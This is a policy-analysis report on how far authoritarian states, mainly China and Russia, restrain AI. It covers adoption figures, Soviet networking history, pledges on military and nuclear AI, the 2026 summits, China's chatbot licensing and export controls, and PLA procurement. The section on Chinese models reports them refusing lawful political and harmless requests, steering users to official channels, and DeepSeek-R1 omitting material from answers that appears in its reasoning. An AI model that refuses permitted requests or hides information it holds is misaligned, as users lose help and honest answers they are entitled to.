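Unver and Ertan, in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that China and the United States both sell AI to authoritarian and democratic governments, contrary to the common view that authoritarian governments buy from China and democracies from the United States. Income seems to matter more than type of government, as Chinese exports cluster in poorer countries and American exports in richer ones. Carrozza and colleagues describe a similar mixture among buyers of surveillance technology in Asia, where Myanmar's military rulers and the governments of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka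 all want facial recognition and content filters.

Trade data are a poor test of restraint, however. They record who supplied the AI, and a government that chose to do without it would be hard to tell apart from one that could not afford it or made its own. The study does show that a country's political system does not neatly determine its supplier.

Figures on use are more direct evidence. In Microsoft's latest estimates, for the second quarter of 2026, the UAE and Singapore have the highest shares of people using generative AI, about twice the American share. Both countries are autocracies, so authoritarian governments do not always keep generative AI from their people.

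High public use of AI in the UAE and Singapore is compatible with a weaker claim, that autocracies use less AI than democracies with similar incomes. Evidence from two rich, small, highly connected countries cannot settle whether that claim is true. Defenders of the idea that insecure rulers block technology could also argue that these two countries' rulers are secure enough not to worry. Testing that argument would require a separate measure of how secure they are. High public use is also weak evidence about whether a state is holding back on frontier training.

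### Income, state capacity and sanctions

Cuba in 2000 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of regime type. Less than 1% of the population had an email account. The government restricted access, but Cuba was also poor, had a weak telephone network and had been under an American embargo for decades. All four would reduce internet use, and no one can tell from the email figure how much each contributed.

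Comparing countries with similar incomes deals with one of these problems. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is harder to account for because it helps a government both spread a technology and control it. A capable state can build networks and train engineers, but it can also censor effectively, which may make it more willing to allow a technology. According to Milner, China had too much web traffic for a few government computers to inspect, so it made internet providers install the filters. A weaker government with the same fears might have had to choose between an open internet and almost none. If it chose almost none, it would have looked more cautious than China.

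Sanctions complicate comparisons of AI adoption more than they did comparisons of internet adoption. Russia and the UAE are both authoritarian, but the UAE is much richer and can buy American technology under licence, while Russia has faced sweeping Western sanctions since 2022. Low AI use in Russia would therefore be weak evidence of caution. Comparing Russia before and after the sanctions would not help much, because the sanctions began months before ChatGPT appeared, which leaves no earlier period of ordinary use. The estimates of AI use in Russia are also unreliable.

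Studies within one country avoid some of this. Every prefecture in the facial-recognition study had the same national government and faced the same foreign export controls, so neither can explain why some bought more than others. But such a study provides no evidence about how China would behave under a different political system.

### Why the Soviet Union did not build a national computer network

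The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and built its own computers, but it never completed a civilian network to match the ones that grew into the internet. Two histories, Slava Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) and Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attribute this more to rivalry between institutions than to fear of free information, although the state was wary enough of free information to keep photocopiers under lock.

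In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel and computer specialist, proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that civilian planners share a network of military computers. The military refused, and Kitov lost his post. During the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, developed a larger plan, later called OGAS. Thousands of local computer centres would collect data from factories and offices and send it to regional centres and then to Moscow, so that planners could run the economy on current figures.

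Whoever ran this network would have gained power over everyone who reported to it, and the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning agency, fought for control of it. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, considered the plan in 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leadership approved only a much reduced version. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

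Fear of free public speech explains little of this, because OGAS was meant for sending economic data upwards, not for public use. It would have strengthened central control, which is why some pro-market economists opposed it. Fear of information did matter in a narrower sense, because factory managers who exaggerated their output, and ministries that depended on their reports, had reason to dislike a system that would give Moscow accurate figures.

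Bureaucratic rivalry doesn't fully explain the failure either. The Politburo could overrule ministries when it cared enough, as it did for missiles and the space programme, so it must have thought OGAS less urgent. Part of the account also comes from Glushkov's recollections, and he had strong reason to blame officials. Still, an outsider who saw only that the network was missing and blamed the leaders' fear of free information would have been mostly wrong.

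During the same decades the Soviet armed forces did build computer networks, for air defence, missile defence and tracking objects in space. Soviet authorities were therefore not reluctant to connect computers in general, and Chinese authorities, whose police bought facial recognition, were not reluctant to use AI in general. In both countries adoption depended on what the technology was for and who would control it. The evidence of delay concerns technology that let the public communicate, and in China that delay did not last. Training a frontier model is neither police work nor public communication, so none of these studies provides an estimate of how cautious an authoritarian government would be about it.

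## What governments say about their own restraint

Officials rarely say how much AI their governments will build, and most Chinese and Russian statements about limits on AI concern weapons. An outsider can ask what each statement commits the state to, what it leaves out and what observation would contradict it.

### When a promise is informative

A promise of restraint should change an outsider's estimate only if a government that means to keep it is more likely to make it than one that doesn't. Suppose a government would gain goodwill worth 10 by announcing a cap on its training runs, and would lose 30 if others caught it breaking the cap. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss from cheating is 1.5, so a government that plans to ignore the cap will announce it anyway, and outsiders learn almost nothing from the announcement. If inspectors raise the chance of getting caught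 to 60%, the expected loss is 18, and a government that plans to cheat does better to stay silent. With these numbers, the announcement becomes informative once the chance of getting caught passes one in three.

Spending money does not by itself show that a government is honest about its restraint. A summit, for example, costs an honest government as much as a dishonest one. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished tying hands, which exposes a government to a penalty only if it later breaks its word, from sinking costs, which means taking a loss at once. Letting inspectors into data centres would tie a government's hands. Scrapping AI chips would be a sunk cost, and it would hurt a government that secretly planned to train large models far more than one that did not.

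Inspection carries risks for honest governments too, because inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets. Refusing to admit them is therefore not proof of cheating.

### Autonomous weapons

In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, China's delegation called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal did not cover developing or making them. In a working paper for the same talks, China gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

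- a payload that can kill;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to stop the device once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- an ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five, very few would qualify. A drone that hunts for radar sets without an operator would fall outside the definition as long as someone could call it back. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China was offering to give up something it had little reason to build. In another paper in 2022, China kept much the same list for "unacceptable" weapons and added an "acceptable" group, which could be highly autonomous if people could suspend them at any time.

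A government could propose a ban on use alone in good faith. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer but not their development, and research on autonomous software would be very hard to police. But a country could break a promise about use only in combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

Russia has promised less. Its diplomats in Geneva have argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia and three others voted against it, and China abstained. Outsiders could rarely disprove a Russian assurance of human control, because Russia reserves the right to define control. Its opposition to a treaty is somewhat better evidence of its intentions, since a government with no plans for such weapons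 would lose little by accepting a ban. But Russia may oppose a ban because it expects others to cheat, and the United States also opposed a treaty in 2018.

China's record at the international summits on military AI is mixed. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023, when the hosts did not invite Russia. It declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, which about 60 countries supported. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. None of these texts is binding or provides for inspection, so signing required very little of China and is weak evidence of restraint. Refusing to sign is weak evidence of a lack of restraint, because a cautious government might object to the wording or the other signatories.

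### The decision to use nuclear weapons

China made its most specific commitment in Lima in November 2024, when Xi met President Joe Biden. According to the White House, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

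The sentence covers the decision to launch but does not mention the software that detects an incoming attack, ranks targets or recommends a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide might depend on all three functions. The two presidents also did not agree on any way to check compliance. A launch system that could fire without a human decision would contradict the statement, but an outsider would need access to one of the most secret parts of the Chinese state to find it.

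Even so, the statement is probably true. A ruler intent on regime survival has good reason to keep personal control of the launch decision, whatever they think of AI in general. The statement is therefore poor evidence of wider restraint, because a government developing AI as fast as possible everywhere else would have been just as willing to agree to it.

### "Human control" in 2026

Xi's phrase is older than the September summit in Washington. Chinese ethical guidelines from 2021 already called for AI to remain under human control, and linked this to people's right to stop an AI system at any time. Xi repeated the phrase in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In the same part of the speech, he also asked for fewer foreign limits on Chinese AI by urging countries not to overstretch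 the idea of national security in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls.

State media present safety and scale as complementary. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, begin their account of Chinese governance with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which they call the world's largest open-source model. Only an AI system that people could no longer stop would contradict Xi's phrase, so training a model that size does not.

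Before the Washington summit, on 12 September, Amodei published a letter calling for the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance, according to the Fortune article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Guo made no claim about China's own pace. If China was already holding back, Beijing passed up an obvious chance to take credit for it and demand the same of Washington. This is only modest evidence against restraint in frontier training, because many in China see slowdown proposals as an American attempt to preserve a lead, and Beijing may have wanted to avoid endorsing one.

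US President Donald Trump rejected the idea just as firmly. On the day Guo spoke, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. At the summit ten days later, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government claimed a general pause. The claims of slowing down that autumn came from the heads of two American companies, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

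### The unwritten agreement on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent, who uses "SI" to mean "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent described the agreement in three substantially different ways.

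| Bessent's wording | What it would cover | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, from supply orders to targets | A person who approves whatever the software recommends |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions only | Autonomous strikes that a government considers minor |
| No major operation "launched without a human being involved" | The start of a large operation | Drones that choose their own targets once a person has ordered the attack |

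"Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an army could involve a person in every decision without leaving them time to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

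VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration the same day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a line on nuclear war but does not mention AI. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

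Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred to leave no record. Or Bessent, who presented the agreement as a major achievement of the trip, may have given Xi's usual phrase a military meaning. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing confirms it, this American account cannot count as a Chinese commitment.

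### Did the planned dialogue meet?

The results of the September summit are easier to check. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days earlier. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

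In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would have given each government a limited view of the other's practice.

By early December, no public report had described a meeting of the dialogue. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It also said Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately, and either government could argue that the presidents' conversation about AI was enough.

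Friction over chips is a more plausible explanation for a missed meeting than scheduling trouble. Washington tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. Scheduling trouble is unconvincing because a new US–China trade board held its first session by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the dialogue did lapse, the available reports do not show which government let it. The lapse would therefore weaken the claim that the two states are managing AI together, but it would not show that China is less cautious than it says.

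### Ranking the claims

The table orders the claims by how much more each would cost China if it were false, starting with the least informative.

| Claim | What would contradict it | Extra cost to China if false |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on military decisions, as Bessent reported it | A major operation that no person had ordered | Almost none, because China published nothing about it |
| Xi's calls for human control | An AI system that people could no longer stop | Very small, because the phrase sets no limit |
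| Call for responsible military use, 2023 | Conduct far outside broad principles | Very small, because nobody checks |
| Call for a ban on using autonomous weapons, 2018 | Combat use of a weapon with all five characteristics | Small, and only in wartime |
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | A system able to launch without a human decision | Large if exposed, but exposure is unlikely |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Repeated missed meetings, or silence after a serious incident | Moderate, because Washington could notice |
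| Inspection of training or weapons | Activity that inspectors find and China did not declare | Large, but China has made no such offer |

The incident channel ranks above the nuclear statement because the other government can sometimes tell when the channel has failed. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing sent no warning, Washington would know the channel had not worked. It would not know whether Beijing had stayed silent deliberately or had never heard about the incident from the company responsible.

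### Reasons to take the statements seriously

Even in an autocracy, a domestic audience can hold a government to its promises. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior figures in many authoritarian states can punish a leader who backs down from a public commitment, though personal dictators largely escape this. This constraint is weak for Xi, who faces fewer internal checks than his recent predecessors did. Much of the Chinese public also sees a slowdown as a way for the United States to get ahead, according to the Fortune article, so abandoning a promise of restraint might be popular.

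A stronger argument is that a leader's phrases serve as instructions. Chinese officials repeat them in plans and regulations, and an official who wants stricter testing can cite Xi on human control when a ministry objects. On this view, the speech in Shanghai was partly aimed at the Chinese bureaucracy, and an outsider should look for the phrase in binding domestic rules that carry penalties. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, called AI a direct threat to the Communist Party's control and urged more government oversight of it. His remark is hard to dismiss as diplomacy because it does nothing for China's image abroad, and it is good evidence that regime survival shapes how senior officials think about AI. But a government can combine the closer supervision he proposed with rapid development.

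Official statements may also reflect experts' influence. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA, told Fortune that Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. But not all influential experts want to slow down. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That rule would be narrower than a general slowdown, but more informative than Xi's phrase because a laboratory could be caught breaking it.

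However, a government can easily lie about a programme that nobody can inspect, as the Soviet Union did about its biological weapons. A government that is not holding back can also make vague statements about restraint without lying. For example, China could keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, attend every summit and call for human control while training the largest models its chips allowed.

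The incident channel offers a practical test of whether governments act on what they say. Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Requiring Chinese developers to report accidents inside their laboratories, including those involving unreleased models, would place a burden on them that no speech has so far.

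## How China's information controls affect the release and use of AI

China has no law capping the size of a training run, but it has binding rules about what a public chatbot may say. A company cannot launch a chatbot to the public until regulators have accepted its test results. The approvals are dated and anyone can question the finished chatbots, so outsiders can check directly whether censorship slows AI.

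### From finished model to public chatbot

China's basic rules for generative AI are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or help people mobilise, which includes almost any general chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

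Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Under these rules, a laboratory can train a model of any size, and a bank can use one internally, without an assessment.

The assessment works much like an exam. Since November 2025 the reference has been a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the firms that helped write it. A company following it goes through these steps:

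1. It samples each source of training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates the list every week.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to breach of copyright. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroes.
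5. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden ones and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse every question about China. The standard limits both answers to forbidden prompts and refusals of permitted ones, but the limit on needless refusals is looser than it looks. If one prompt in 1,000 is forbidden, a model at both limits would refuse about 50 of the 999 permitted prompts and probably the forbidden one, so about 98% of its refusals would be needless. Real chatbots should refuse a smaller share of permitted prompts, because most people ask about homework or cooking rather than the delicate subjects in the standard's permitted test questions.

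Complying with the standard may be harder or easier in practice than its text suggests. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator made companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the standard's minimum. But the standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter provisions, because Chinese firms compete fiercely and update their models often.

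### How long approval takes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company did not offer it in China, which began blocking it in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The first Chinese chatbots opened to the public on 31 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT.

Censorship cannot account for all nine months, because Chinese firms first had to build their chatbots. The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) reports that Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March. Baidu then let only invited users try it. The controls can therefore explain at most the five and a half months between the unveiling and the public launch, and Baidu presumably spent some of that time improving the product. Approval came quickly once there was a procedure. TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies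 granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reports that approval came two weeks after the rules took effect, and interprets it as a softening.

The number of approved services has since grown fast. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with another 435 applications registered separately because they run on an already approved model. The regulator accepted about 20 services a month in 2024 and 37 a month in 2025. These totals leave out failed submissions and products that nobody dared to submit, so they can't show how strict the regulator is. But the regulator almost doubled its pace of approvals, so it is unlikely to be using the procedure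 to keep chatbots scarce.

| Use of AI in China | What the company needs | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | Approval under rules that did not yet exist when Baidu unveiled it | At most 5½ months |
| New public chatbot on the company's own model | Full assessment and filing | 3 to 6 months |
| Public application on an approved model | Simpler registration | 2 to 3 months |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | A Chinese partner's model, then approval | 18 months |
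| ChatGPT and most other foreign chatbots | No approval so far | Indefinite |
| Research, training and in-house use | Nothing under the 2023 measures | None |

The estimates for ordinary filings come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes a guide to the procedure, and are not official statistics. Companies can keep working on a product while they wait, so the commercial delay may be shorter than the wait. Part of the wait comes from having to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a generative AI product needs one filing for its algorithm with the central regulator and another for the service with a provincial office.

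Apple's long wait for approval in China probably had more to do with trade than with speech controls. The company introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features, in mid-2024. According to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, which cites Reuters, Apple began submitting it to the Chinese authorities in early 2025, and they suspended their review that June. They approved it in July 2026. By then, about 95 million iPhones in China could run the features, according to an analyst in Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu*.

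Apple's AI features in China rely on Alibaba's Qwen model. Techlicious' *China clears Apple’s AI features for launch on iPhones* notes that Chinese phone makers were already selling assistants built on Alibaba's and Baidu's models while Apple waited for clearance. Regulators who had accepted Qwen's answers on Chinese phones had little reason to worry about them on iPhones. The Financial Times blamed the delay on the trade war at the time. But Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers received formal clearance for on-device AI in the same batch as Apple, so some of the delay may reflect a new procedure that applied to everyone.

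Democracies delay AI products too. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes a number of late or cancelled releases there to regulation, mainly data protection law. A wait of a few months for a licence is therefore not distinctively authoritarian, but the Chinese procedure differs in including a political exam.

### What Chinese models refuse to say

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

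The censorship included inaccurate answers as well as refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology does not explain the pattern well. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study to predate the 2023 measures. That suggests the rules mattered, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, which may have made its developers less cautious.

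In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. General caution about politics cannot explain that difference. American models showed a smaller difference, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries, so Chinese rules may not be the only cause.

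The models also refused 60% of requests to organise people but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of organising requests even when the aim was to support the government. A ruler who wants the regime to survive would want this pattern, since people who learn to organise for the government can later organise against it. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking anyone to act, which is more blocking than this motive requires. However, when Liu and colleagues compared political with non-political harmful requests across eight Chinese and American models, the Chinese models' extra caution on political requests could easily have been due to chance.

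Counting refusals misses quieter forms of censorship. In Chinese, the same four models steered the user towards official channels or gave heavily qualified replies in 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, also left information out. Asked in Chinese about 646 sensitive topics, the model often mentioned sensitive material in its reasoning but omitted it from the answer.

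### Whether censorship costs capability or users

In everyday use, refusals are uncommon. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models across a wide range of social issues and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. Its refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. These rates are far below Pan and Xu's 36% because they chose questions likely to trigger censorship. DeepSeek also refused some harmless requests, including one from Pan and Xu for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

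ChinaTalk's 2024 *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found little sign that the rules were holding Chinese developers back. The rules limited what the models would say, but the best models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Many observers that year expected the rules to hold developers back, as the Axios headline put it.

Censorship seems to restrict what Chinese models will answer without much damaging their abilities. The American company Perplexity came closest to testing this experimentally in February 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original had avoided. If censorship had been suppressing the model's abilities in mathematics and reasoning, its scores should have risen, but Perplexity reported that they barely changed. Liu and colleagues also found that three of the four Chinese models correctly classified 95%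 of the criticism as involving no organising, even though they often refused to help with it.

Neither test covers how the rules hinder earlier stages of development. Filtering training data might remove useful material, and engineers who write thousands of political test questions aren't improving the model. This probably affects small firms most. Nobody has trained two otherwise identical models with and without Chinese rules, so the size of these effects is unknown, but they have not stopped Chinese developers from approaching the capabilities of the best American models.

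The number of users lost to censorship is harder to estimate. Approved services had more than 600 million registered users by the end of 2024, according to Cui, although one person can hold several accounts. Some people must have stopped using chatbots that avoid their questions. Many others may never ask about politics, and those who do have no legal uncensored alternative, so a Chinese firm loses few customers by complying with the controls.

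### The push to adopt

While the internet regulator was testing chatbots, the rest of the government was trying to spread AI as widely as possible. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" that covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not specify how to measure adoption, so local governments will be able to choose measures that show success.

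The spending had started earlier. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers that subsidise compute, and local purchases of drones and smart-city systems. China aims for its AI industry to be worth $100 billion by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. RAND also finds waste, including poor allocation of AI chips.

Local governments use AI as well as sponsor it. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Futian district in Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models for tasks such as checking documents. Officials had career reasons to advertise such projects, so their reports of time saved may be exaggerated. But their eagerness shows that they did not expect Beijing to disapprove.

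The licensing rules and the adoption drive conflict less than they seem to, because a model that checks permit applications inside a government office doesn't help citizens organise and isn't covered by the 2023 measures. Police facial recognition grew in the same way. A government that feared AI in general would not aim for 90% adoption, but one that feared only losing control of AGI might, since devices and office software are close to what Tegmark calls tool AI. The adoption plan is therefore weak evidence about frontier training.

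### Control in confident and anxious years

The balance between control and growth has shifted over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace the Communist Party's cycle of tightening when it feels strong and loosening when it feels behind through four periods since 2017:

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, almost no regulation |
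| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | A crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Looser rules and support for growth |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek-R1, but with a weak economy | Unsettled |

The drafting of the chatbot rules supports this account. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that covered research and development and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text, published three months later, exempted research, and providers only had to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The ban on subversive content remained, so the government eased the requirements on companies but kept its main political controls.

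The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that enforcement is also lenient, because the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict penalties would hurt its own projects. Where other laws set no penalty, the text lets officials begin with a warning or an order to correct the problem, and suspend the service only if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

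Regulators are less lenient about politics. Between April and July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes significantly stronger enforcement at the end of 2025 and plans for new rules on chatbots that imitate people.

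The cycle is plausible, but the evidence for it is only three changes of direction. Until 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, so either could have been driving policy. They have since diverged. If confidence mattered most, the regulator should have tightened controls in 2025, and if growth mattered most, it should have loosened them. It did both, policing political content more actively while approving chatbots almost twice as fast. A harsh campaign against forbidden answers is therefore poor evidence that China is slowing AI as a whole.

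### Limits on sending AI abroad

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its first broad controls on exporting advanced AI. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a list of restricted exports. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Companies could need a licence to export models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that models ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety could also need one. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

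In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code by itself, and said the rules would keep AI under human control. The concern may be sincere, but the draft is badly designed to address it. The controls would not cover models already published with open weights, and new open-source projects would get automatic licences, so a hostile group could still download these models.

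Industrial policy explains the draft better than fear of losing control of AI does. The same document would restrict 12 solar technologies, which carry no such risk, and five in biomedicine. China also has an advantage to protect in both fields. Chinese regulators applied similar logic to imports when they limited purchases of Nvidia chips.

The draft export rules also presuppose that Chinese companies will build the models they cover, and they don't limit training or using those models in China. The rules could slow development indirectly by cutting foreign revenue, or encourage companies to publish weights to qualify for an automatic licence. A month before the draft appeared, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Under the proposed rules, Alibaba might need a licence to install one of these models in a foreign customer's data centre, but not to train it.

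## Military procurement records and recovered weapons

China's chatbot rules cover only services for the public, so they do not restrict the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA keeps its major weapons programmes secret, but its units advertise many smaller purchases so that companies can bid, and researchers collect the advertisements. Evidence about Russia comes from drones that crash on Ukrainian territory, which Ukrainian specialists can take apart.

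### How a tender becomes evidence

PLA bodies post notices on a procurement platform that carries about 25,000 a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The fullest studies of the AI-related notices come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. To find them, the researchers searched a larger collection for Chinese keywords and also used an OpenAI language model to classify each notice as AI-related or not. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The researchers also used the model to translate the notices and checked some of the translations against the Chinese.

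The count of 9,000 requests includes anything that might support AI, such as drones, data management systems and virtual-reality equipment, so many of the requests are for fairly ordinary goods.

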